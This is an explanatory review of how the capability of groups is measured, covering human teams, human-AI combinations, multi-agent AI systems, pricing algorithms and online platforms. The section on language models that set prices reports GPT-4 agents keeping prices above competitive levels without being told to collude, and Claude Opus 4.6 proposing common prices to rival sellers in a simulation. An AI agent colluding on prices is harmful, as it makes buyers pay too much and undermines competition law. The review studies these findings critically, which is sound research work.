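A single score can still summarize a group's capability, but it leaves out more than it seemed to. Two teams can have the same overall score even though one keeps forgetting who can do what and the other can't agree on its aims. They would need different help, and they would probably perform differently on a task that depended mainly on memory.

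The new model also doesn't show that a general ability lies behind the three parts. Three parts have only three correlations between them, and a general factor with three loadings can usually reproduce these exactly. A model in which memory, attention and reasoning are separate but correlated abilities would then fit the data equally well. The numbers of studies, people and groups are also the same as in the 2021 analysis, which found an excellent fit for one factor, so this is not an independent replication.

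Kommol and colleagues found that the three-part model works especially well for established groups, whose members have had time to learn how to work together. This makes sense for memory in particular, because strangers can hardly know who knows what. The finding also suggests that experiments on strangers may miss much of what makes a long-standing team good.

### From small groups to companies and markets

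Nearly all of this evidence comes from groups of two to six people who worked on tasks for a few hours at most. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of the field, leaves out crowds because they belong to a higher level of analysis. No result above shows that a company, let alone a market, has a collective intelligence factor.

Groups of different sizes are harder to compare because a larger group has more resources. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) traces many advantages of groups to their having more senses, memory and processing power than one individual. In Blanchard and colleagues' experiment, students working alone answered 48% of short number puzzles correctly, and pairs answered 70%. But each pair used two people's time on every puzzle and then discussed it. If two people each have a 48% chance of finding the answer, at least one of them will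 find it up to 73% of the time, so pairs could have scored about 70% just by recognising a right answer when one of them had it. Studies of groups that include AI often compare the group with its best member, who is harder to beat than the average member. A fair test of companies would have to fix the staff, money and time that each could use.

It would also need many companies doing the same tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester estimate that researchers need 84 groups for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. A retail chain with a hundred branches might run such a study by having each branch forecast demand, negotiate with a supplier, rearrange its shifts and deal with a batch of complaints. The chain would also have to measure the staff's individual abilities, or it couldn't tell a well-organised branch from one that had hired better people.

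Even then, the test would measure only how well branches pursue goals that head office has set. In the experiments, groups never had to decide which problem was worth solving. A kettle firm has to decide whether to make another kettle, and it can fail by choosing the wrong project, even if it carries that project out efficiently. To include that ability, researchers would have to give companies a budget and a broad aim, let them choose their own projects and wait several years for the results. By then, luck would account for much of the difference between companies.

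Researchers would have to choose the tasks for a market, because it has no central authority to accept one and its traders don't share a goal. In a laboratory market, they can tell each trader what a good is worth to them, which fixes the greatest possible gain from trade, and then score the market by the share of that gain the traders achieve. Other tasks might test how well the market adjusts to a sudden shortage, or how well its prices forecast an event about which each trader knows a little. With enough separate markets, researchers could check whether those that do well on one task also do well on the others. If so, markets would have something like a general capability, even if none of them had these tasks as goals.

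## Measuring the capability of groups that include AI

Adding AI to a group makes it harder to choose a fair baseline. The AI may be much better than the people at some tasks and much worse at others, and running it again usually costs far less than hiring another person. Studies use at least three baselines, and the same group can do well against one and badly against the rest.

### Three baselines

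Suppose a retailer must decide whether each of 100 returned kettles is safe to resell. Ann judges 80 of them correctly, Ben 60 and an AI model 70. When the three discuss each kettle, they get 75 right. A discussion costs as much as three separate judgements, so for the same money the retailer could have had each of them judge every kettle alone and taken the majority verdict. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority verdict would be right for about 79 kettles.

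| Baseline | Correct | The group, with 75 correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average member | 70 | 5 better |
| Best member (Ann) | 80 | 5 worse |
| Same resources without the group (majority vote) | 79 | 4 worse |

The group does better than a typical member, but the retailer would do better still to leave the job to Ann, and the discussion itself made the results worse. However, if the retailer identifies Ann as the best member from her results on these same 100 kettles, part of her lead may be luck.

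The retailer could also use the same resources to pay Ann to spend three times as long on each kettle. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose dividing a group's performance by the best result a single agent can achieve on the same budget. If Ann got 85 right with the extra time, the ratio would be 75/85, or 0.88. Only a ratio above 1 would count as a gain from collaboration.

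### People working with AI

The usual reference on how well people perform with AI has been *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

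Two of the tasks in the meta-analysis came from the same researchers, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The same pattern held across the whole collection. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). A person had the final say in over 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice on it.

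The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds and reads new experiments and updates the averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new and all about generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

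A small part of this shortfall comes from the method, because taking the higher of two noisy scores overstates how good the better party is. If a person and an AI are equally good, and each score is about as uncertain as an average over 50 people, the overstatement is 0.08, which is too small to explain the result.

The 2024 and 2026 figures are too uncertain to show that the shortfall has grown. But there is some reason to expect it to grow, because stronger AI will outperform humans working alone on more tasks, and those are the tasks on which the earlier analysis found losses. The new analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are probably much less capable than current ones.

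It also reports tentative evidence that combinations in which the person and the AI did different parts of the task performed better against both baselines. This result comes from one of many exploratory comparisons, with no correction for their number, so it needs to be tested in experiments before anyone relies on it.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people too little chance to learn. Across its 74 papers, a typical study had one session of about 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. When the AI explained its advice and people also got feedback, the combination tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone (g = 0.3), although the interval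 included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, it did clearly worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). This makes sense, since people can hardly learn which explanations to trust without finding out which answers were right. But no experiment varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

### Synergy with which baseline?

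The word "synergy" causes some confusion here. For Vaccaro and colleagues, it means beating both the person and the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, use it for an improvement on the person alone. They studied 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without AI, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In its simplest form,

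ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

where P is the probability that someone of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI.

Help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and help from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B raised it by 23. However, a person would also gain 29 points by copying every answer from a model that was 29 points more accurate than they were. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) similarly objects that many studies compare only people alone with people using AI, which can't show whether the AI replaced the person's contribution or the two produced something jointly.

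Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to work with AI is distinct from the ability to work alone. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but not alone. A firm that chose staff to work with AI by testing them without it might therefore choose the wrong people.

Testing the AI alone can mislead as well. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark in conversation with a model. The model's accuracy alone did not predict the pair's accuracy. Evaluators therefore have to measure the pair directly, and doing that well takes a lot of data. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI help had 1.24 times the AI's odds of success, but the 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so they could have been much better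 or much worse than the AI alone.

### AI as a facilitator

AI can also help a group without contributing an answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three people choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each candidate had ten attributes. All three members knew four of them, and each member also knew two that the others didn't, so the group had to pool its information to find the best candidate.

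In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator followed the chat. After new messages, it rated how much it would help to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative. If the highest rating was over 70 out of 100, it sent a message of that kind, either to the whole group or privately to one member. It wasn't given the candidates' attributes.

| Facilitator | Groups that chose correctly |
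| --- | --- |
| None | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

Córdova and colleagues used groups with no facilitator as the baseline because most real groups don't have one. These groups did no better than a group that agreed on a candidate at random. Since the baseline had no human facilitator, the experiment doesn't show whether AI facilitates as well as a person would. It also can't show that discussion was the best way to decide, because the right candidate was the one with the most attributes rated exceptional, and anyone who had all thirty ratings could have found it by counting.

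It is less clear why facilitation worked. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous. They may have pooled more information or just been better at reaching agreement. Groups whose members received the facilitator's messages together revealed more private facts about the right candidate (2.3 on average, against 1.7 without a facilitator). Groups whose members received messages privately revealed 1.9, which wasn't significantly more than without a facilitator, yet they chose correctly as often as the groups that received messages together. This suggests agreement accounts for at least some of the gain.

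### An equal budget for groups of AI agents

Groups of AI agents are easier to compare at equal cost, because researchers can count the tokens (pieces of text) that each agent generates. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, convert a group's tokens into the number of independent agents that the same tokens would pay for, n. They then check whether the group beats three references in turn:

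1. a single agent
2. the majority vote of n independent agents
3. the probability that at least one of the n agents is right, known as pass@n

If an agent answers a given question correctly with probability p, then

pass@n = 1 − average of (1 − p)ⁿ

where the average is over all the questions. No way of choosing among n independent answers can do better than this, whether by voting, by confidence or by asking a judge, because there is nothing right to choose if all n answers are wrong. A group that beats pass@n must therefore have produced correct answers through its interaction.

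This is very hard to do when every agent sees the whole task. If each agent has a 60% chance on every question, pass@4 is already 97%. Copies of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, which lowers pass@4. If four copies always solve half of the questions and each has a 20% chance on the rest, each still averages 60%, but pass@4 is only 80%. He et al. treat pass@n as the limit on what extra agents can add when all of them have the same information. Their proof covers only choosing among independent answers, though, and a discussion could in principle lead to an answer that none of the agents would have found alone.

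Organising agents rarely helped in these experiments. None of the three published methods tested beat a majority vote on any of six benchmarks where every agent had the full question. On a set of very difficult science questions, four agents that debated for two rounds got 89.9% right, which was not a confirmed improvement on one agent. Pass@n, the share of questions that at least one of n independent attempts gets right, was about 95% for the same number of tokens.

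The results were different when each agent had only some of the facts, as when each interviewer for a job has seen a different reference. In HiddenBench, a set of 65 decisions, the facts that all four agents know point to the wrong option.

| What the four agents do | Correct | Tokens, in agents | Pass@n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write on a shared message board | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% |
| Debate for two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
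| Debate for three rounds, knowing that the facts are split | 84.1% | 11.1 | 73.2% |
| Forward only their private facts | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |

Forwarding facts was the most accurate of these methods and used the fewest resources. In debates, agents sent each other conclusions they had drawn from partial information, and the others adopted them. But a single agent with all the facts and an equal budget got 94.2% right, so the group's advantage was about one decision in 65. The group is clearly useful only when something prevents one agent from having all the facts.

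The overhead of organising can also outweigh its benefits. In one variant, each agent could read only one message but could transfer that right to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one of the four identical agents ended up able to read everything. Allowing such transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%, but the group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents and spent about two-thirds of them on negotiating and waiting. When the researchers appointed one agent to read everything, accuracy was 86% and the group used about half as many tokens.

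He and colleagues also trained groups on their own work, without an answer key. On a set of decisions similar to HiddenBench, groups of small agents started 25 percentage points below pass@n. After one generation of training they were 3 points below it, and after two they were 16 points above. These figures use the pass@n of untrained agents, which is easier to beat, but the second generation also beat the pass@n of its own members.

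In a planning task, the share of problems solved rose from 61% to 95% over four generations. Here the members became much better individually. By the third generation, the group submitted a valid plan for 94.0% of problems, and at least one of its members had a valid plan for 94.7%. The group was therefore very good at picking a valid plan, but it didn't solve problems for which no member had one.

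### When more agents help

A Google-led team studied a wider range of tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The original version covered 180 experiments on four benchmarks (Kahn, *Google researchers unlock some truths about getting AI agents to actually work*, 2025), and a later version covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The baseline was a single agent running the same model with the same tools, plus extra reasoning steps to make up for working alone.

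| Task | Single agent | Worst team reported | Best team reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

The team columns give the change relative to the single agent's score. The average change over all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but the results varied enormously. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, but making an object in Minecraft is not. In one example, a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe, check the inventory and craft the object, although a single agent could do it all in three steps.

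Teams in which one agent coordinates the others did best on financial analysis but worst, of the structures reported, on command-line tasks. This offers little support for a collective intelligence factor in AI teams, though some of the scores come from only 20 problems each.

To match resources, Kim and colleagues limited the total number of reasoning steps, but they report that teams still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. The extra computation makes the losses more striking and may account for part of the gain in financial analysis.

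The most discussed rule of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a task's problems. The evidence for such a precise figure is weak. Kim and colleagues calculated it from two coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and their results include exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Some teams beat the single agent at office work, where it already solved 63% of problems, and some did much worse than it at command-line tasks, where it solved 34%. The models tested are also at least about a year old, and single agents now solve more of the problems in many such tasks.

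### Creative teams

Human teams provide another baseline. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents with 341 from human teams, on problems such as reducing plastic waste. Five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from, and the creativity score was the product of the two ratings. AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.50 standard deviations. The AI teams' ideas were much more novel and about equally useful.

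Most of this very large difference does not come from teamwork, because single AI agents also beat the human teams easily.

| Model | Human teams | Single agent | Best AI team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.151 | 0.253 | 0.298 |
| o3, low effort | 0.151 | 0.289 | 0.345 |
| o3, high effort | 0.151 | 0.306 | 0.345 |

A single agent achieved between 69% and 80% of the best teams' lead over human teams. Using a team instead of a single agent added between 0.39 and 0.61 standard deviations, but this is probably an overestimate because Hu and colleagues compared the single agent with whichever team set-up did best. Teams of six did no better than teams of three. A test with equal token use would let one agent write ideas until it had used as many tokens as the team, then submit the one it rated highest.

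### Two million agents on Moltbook

All these groups had a task, but the more than two million members of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, don't have to answer anyone. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a population is collectively intelligent, which they define as the group doing better than its best member. They posted problems from accounts that looked like ordinary agents' accounts and waited for replies.

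The study used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of extremely hard questions from many academic fields, each posted on Moltbook for AI agents to discuss. The discussion threads reached the right answer to three of them (0.14%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that commonly run Moltbook's agents, answered 15.7% correctly on its own, and GPT-5.2 answered 7.0%. But 98.4% of the posts got no comments. On the 35 questions that did get comments, the threads got three right, GPT-5.2 five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven, which is too small a difference to show that the discussions were worse than a single model.

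Li and colleagues also checked whether the comments helped models answer the same 35 questions, after removing any comments that gave an answer. Of nine models, three improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. The changes were between one and four questions. GPT-5.2, for example, got two more right with the comments, but its score without them also differed by two questions between two parts of the study. The test is therefore very weak evidence about whether the comments helped.

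Two easier tasks are more revealing. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and put some of the necessary facts in separate comments from other accounts. Ninety-three of the posts got no reply from ordinary agents. The other ten got 17 comments, of which 12 were attempts to solve the problem, and 11 of those were right. In the other task, an agent only had to read a number and post the next one in the sequence. Of 50 posts, 35 got no response, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the other 15 continued the sequence correctly.

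This is hard to attribute to inability. The agents that tried the arithmetic problems could combine facts from several comments, although agents may be more likely to reply to problems they can solve. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how rarely the agents interact, and they found similarly shallow discussions across the platform. Most replies in the counting task were spam or off topic, which looks more like indifference than difficulty with counting.

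Some agents may have left questions unanswered because they never saw them, rather than because they lacked ability or interest. An agent that ignores a stranger's exam question may also be pursuing its own goals well. The comparison with a single model also involves very unequal effort, since Moltbook's agents wrote roughly one comment for every 19 hard questions, while each model on its own had to answer all of them.

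Whether 0.14% is a fair measure of Moltbook's capability depends on what counts as its resources. It is a reasonable estimate of what someone gets by posting a hard question there, but it is almost no evidence of what two million agents could do if their owners told them to work on it. To find out, researchers could ask a random sample of owners to have their agents answer the next hundred posts they see, and record which posts each agent opened. They could then compare the resulting threads with answers from the same number of agents working alone.

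## Markets with pricing algorithms

The two kettle programs that copy each other can keep prices high without either taking account of profit. High prices can also have other causes that don't involve collusion. Software that estimates demand while ignoring rivals will underestimate how many customers a price rise would lose. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) links this mistake to high prices. How sellers respond when one seller's costs change is a better sign than high prices of whether they act as one agent.

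### Changing one seller's costs

In an invented market, two sellers offer identical goods, and the price is 1 minus their total output. At first, neither has any costs. If the sellers act independently, each produces 0.33 and the price is 0.33. A single owner of both would produce 0.5 in total, split between them in any way, and charge 0.5.

Now seller 2's unit cost rises to 0.1. If each seller chooses its most profitable output given the other's, seller i produces

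qᵢ = (1 − 2cᵢ + cⱼ)/3

where cᵢ is its own unit cost and cⱼ its rival's. Seller 2 cuts back somewhat and seller 1 expands a little. A single owner would close seller 2, because it has no reason to make anything at the higher cost.

| After the cost rise | Seller 1 makes | Seller 2 makes | Price | Joint profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent sellers | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.206 |
| Cartel without side payments | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.233 |
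| Single owner | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

A cartel can't easily copy the single owner by closing seller 2, which earns 0.071 as an independent firm and would refuse to close unless seller 1 paid it. The cartel in the table has no such payments. Its outputs maximize seller 1's profit while keeping both sellers producing and leaving seller 2 no worse off than under competition. The cartel achieves 61% of the extra profit that a single owner would make, so separate firms can be partly unified.

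Seller 2's output distinguishes the cartel from the single owner, but the price alone would hardly do so, since both charge 0.5 before the change and about 0.5 after it. The function that the sellers' behaviour maximises also has to be joint profit, not just any function, because Slade showed that independent sellers in this market maximise one too.

The result is this extreme only because the goods are identical and unit costs are constant. If some buyers preferred seller 2's brand, a single owner might shrink that business rather than close it.

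### Programs that learned to punish

The best-known simulations of pricing software are now history as far as the technology goes, but they remain the most thorough. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table that estimates how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. After every period it updates one entry:

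new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit now + δ · best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ, which was 0.95, how much it cares about the future. Two such programs sold slightly different products and chose among 15 prices. They knew nothing about demand and remembered only the last period's prices. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the profit gain as

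Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

This came to between 70% and 90%. To find out why neither program undercut the other, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in over 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory of past prices, they could not punish a price cut, and they priced almost competitively.

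Economists usually treat such punishment as the mark of collusion, but it is evidence against the two programs being a single agent. Someone who owned both shops would have no reason to start a price war between them, yet after a small forced price cut, both programs went below the forced price. Threats are useful only because each program could otherwise gain at the other's expense.

Calvano and colleagues also varied costs across separate markets, keeping them fixed within each market and giving the programs time to learn. When one seller's unit cost was a quarter of the other's, the profit gain was 71%, compared with 85% when costs were equal. To maximise joint profit, the lower-cost seller would have had to expand and the other to contract. Instead, the programs settled on a split that gave the less efficient seller a disproportionate share of the gain, roughly as a cartel without side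 payments would.

Another test varies demand. In a boom, a seller has more to gain by undercutting its rivals, an incentive that a single owner of all the sellers would not have. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that prices set by Q-learning algorithms vary with this incentive as the theory of collusion predicts.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to real markets. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or over a year and a half at one price change a minute. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales that don't matter to a firm. The result also depends on the algorithm and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) let seven standard learning algorithms compete in a market where the cheapest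 seller gets every customer. Prices ended close to cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB.

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station priced. After adoption, margins rose at stations with competitors nearby, but not at local monopolies. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted, by 28% according to the 2020 working paper. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since a tool that only predicted demand better should have helped monopolies too. It doesn't show that the two stations maximised their joint profit. Their response to a rise in wholesale costs that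 hit only one of them would be better evidence on whether they did.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. They tested two prompts, one that stressed profit again and one that pointed out that a lower price usually increases the number of units sold. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. The runs date from the winter of 2023–24, but a later check with GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

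Each agent wrote down its plans for the next period. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. When they used a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by about as much. In both cases the researchers also erased the agent's notes, which may account for part of the change, but erasing notes alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

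The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker. With the first prompt, an agent charged about 10p less after its rival had charged £1 less, and with the second only about 2p less. The total response with the first prompt was still only about 20p after counting the agents' tendency to repeat their own last price. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically responded to a forced cut from 1.78 to 1.43 by dropping to about 1.54. These results aren't strictly comparable, because Fish and colleagues studied ordinary price movements, which may not show how an agent would respond to a large cut.

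In more recent studies, such high prices depend heavily on the set-up. Bichler and colleagues tested language models in their market for identical goods. Agents that set a price every period after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high when competing against a copy of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries of their own results and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved close to the competitive price. In further tests, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history made the most difference.

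One of their pairings comes close to a direct test of the goal. A learning algorithm called coin betting kept its price just below the language model's high price and took 71% of the two sellers' profit over 300 periods. Because the sellers had identical goods and costs, joint profit didn't depend on which one made the sale, so an agent maximizing joint profit would have had no reason to respond to losing sales. But after about 200 periods the language model gave up its high price, and both prices fell to about 19% of the ceiling. The language model had apparently kept its price high for its own profit.

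High prices are harder to sustain when there are more sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents running a small DeepSeek model took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained collusion with two sellers and 542 with four. With five sellers, none of the ten runs reached sustained collusion within 1,000 rounds.

Agents that can talk to each other can coordinate more easily. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival vending businesses. But sellers can sometimes divide a market without talking. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models could each make several products but came to specialise. This resembles what a single owner would do after a cost change. It also removes a cartel's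 need for side payments, since each firm can have its own product. But if one firm's costs then rose for its product, a single owner would simply move production to the other firm, while a cartel would have to compensate the owner of the firm that lost it.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can be sustained without threats, so regulators who look only for threats can miss them. In the paper's model, seller A uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does at least as well as the best fixed price would have done. Seller B draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to A.

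A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose nobody will pay more than 1, neither seller has costs and the cheaper one makes the sale. B chooses its distribution so that, for any p between r and 1, it charges more than p with probability r/p. At a price of p, A then sells with probability r/p and earns r on average, wherever in that range it sets its price. If B tilts the distribution very slightly, A's best choice becomes a price just below 1, and A learns to charge it. B now makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and earns

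r · ln(1/r)

on average. This is highest when r = 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns 0.37 and buyers pay 0.74 on average, although competition would have driven the price almost to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' theorems guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but their numerical results also support a figure of at least 0.74.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this isn't collusion, because only B behaves uncompetitively. A does what any good pricing algorithm should do when demand is stable, and it can't distinguish B's random prices from ordinary variation in demand. Buyers pay too much whether or not this counts as collusion, but the objection seems to rule out a shared goal. If B switched to undercutting, A would lower its price too. And two sellers that shared the goal of maximizing joint profit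 would both charge 1 and earn 0.5 each.

High prices can also arise when neither seller is trying to keep them high. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe earlier work in which identical algorithms experiment with prices in sync, so neither learns what it would gain by undercutting the other. This may be why UCB kept prices at 93% of the ceiling when Bichler and colleagues ran copies of it against each other, although each copy learned only from its own profit. A model that treats the copies as one agent would predict those prices well until someone replaced one of them with a different algorithm.

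### Agents that ruin each other

Pricing agents can also push prices far too low. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated five firms run by the same language model and selling the same good for 365 days. Each firm paid 1 per unit and 2 a day in overheads. An average of 30 buyers a day compared three firms' prices and bought from the cheapest. They ran each market three times, for a total of 15 firms per model.

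| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 of 15 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 of 15 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 1.94 |

With Gemini, firms undercut each other until they were selling at a loss, and the survivor then charged more than three times its costs. No firm aimed at this outcome, and the firms would have been collectively better off at almost any steady price above cost. A single owner trying to save on overheads would have closed the surplus firms on the first day and avoided the price war, but an observer who saw only the end might think such an owner had been in charge. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, give the 2010 "flash crash" in share prices as a real case of trading algorithms whose interaction caused a collapse.

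But the simulated market was unusually harsh. The profit formula includes a daily tax of 5% of a firm's cash, which would shrink the initial 500 to about 23 in two months. When buyers compared all five prices, over 65% of firms failed even when Karten and colleagues told every firm never to sell below cost, probably because the cheapest firm made every sale and the rest had overheads but no sales. So the market's rules cause some of the bankruptcies, though they can't explain why Claude's firms all survived under the same rules as Gemini's.

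Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to keep prices steady. When firms running it were present, 68% of the untrained firms survived, compared with none before the training. This could happen without the market having acquired a goal, because rivals are less likely to go bankrupt when some firms stay out of a price war.

### What courts accept as coordination

The largest legal test of pricing software so far involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software helped them collude. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million in a related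 case (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). RealPage has also settled with the federal government, but a group of states wants to continue its own case (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

A settlement doesn't establish that anyone colluded. Judge Waverly Crenshaw's ruling of December 2023, which let the renters' main claim go ahead, is the best guide to what the court would accept. He found that the most persuasive sign of an agreement was that landlords gave RealPage their confidential data, knowing that their competitors did the same and that RealPage would use all of it to recommend rents. The Justice Department's 2025 settlement with RealPage likewise restricts the software's use of competitors' confidential data. In 2024, a federal judge in Nevada dismissed a similar suit against Las Vegas hotels, partly because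 the plaintiffs had not alleged that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

So the courts looked mainly for an agreement, and treated data sharing as a sign of one. Calvano and colleagues' programs would leave no such evidence, because they share no private data and exchange no messages, yet they get most of the way to monopoly profit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that courts have read the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, as requiring an express agreement. But Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official who warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so prosecutors may still expect firms to understand their software.

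Proof of an agreement would not show that the landlords are a single agent either, because they could pool their data while each still set rents for its own profit. A cost-change test would measure how the landlords respond when one landlord's running costs per occupied flat go up. If they acted as a single owner, they would leave more of that landlord's flats empty and fill the others first, even though that landlord would lose money.

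## Online platforms and their users

The landlords in the RealPage case were separate firms, but a social media platform is run by one company that can change everyone's feed at once. This can lead people to treat the whole platform as an agent. For example, those who see many furious posts in their feeds often conclude that the platform wants them to be angry.

### Three candidates for the agent

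"The platform" can mean at least three different things, each with its own possible goal.

| Candidate | Goal it might have | What would be evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ranking algorithm | High engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time | After retraining, it ranks posts differently if users have started to engage with different ones |
| The company | Profit, or perhaps its owner's political aims | Its managers change the algorithm's target when the old one stops serving the aim |
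| Company, algorithm, creators and users together | An as-if objective, such as a high level of anger | Anger returns by another route when somebody blocks the first |

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten types of engagement (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A ranking formula that never changes would fail Kenton and colleagues' test, as the thermostat does, but an algorithm that engineers keep retraining on new data is more likely to pass.

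The company chooses the algorithm's goal. A CNN report carried by KEYT quotes an internal Facebook note about the decision to "goal on meaningful interactions". Staff had little more than a month to decide how much a like should count compared with a comment. They decided by surveying tens of thousands of users and analysing the company's data. A company can drop a target that no longer suits it, so the algorithm's goal is only indirect evidence of the company's goal.

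The third candidate includes people who make posts and videos that they hope the algorithm will rank highly. Whether to put these people inside the boundary is partly a choice, but what they produce clearly affects how much angry content a feed can contain.

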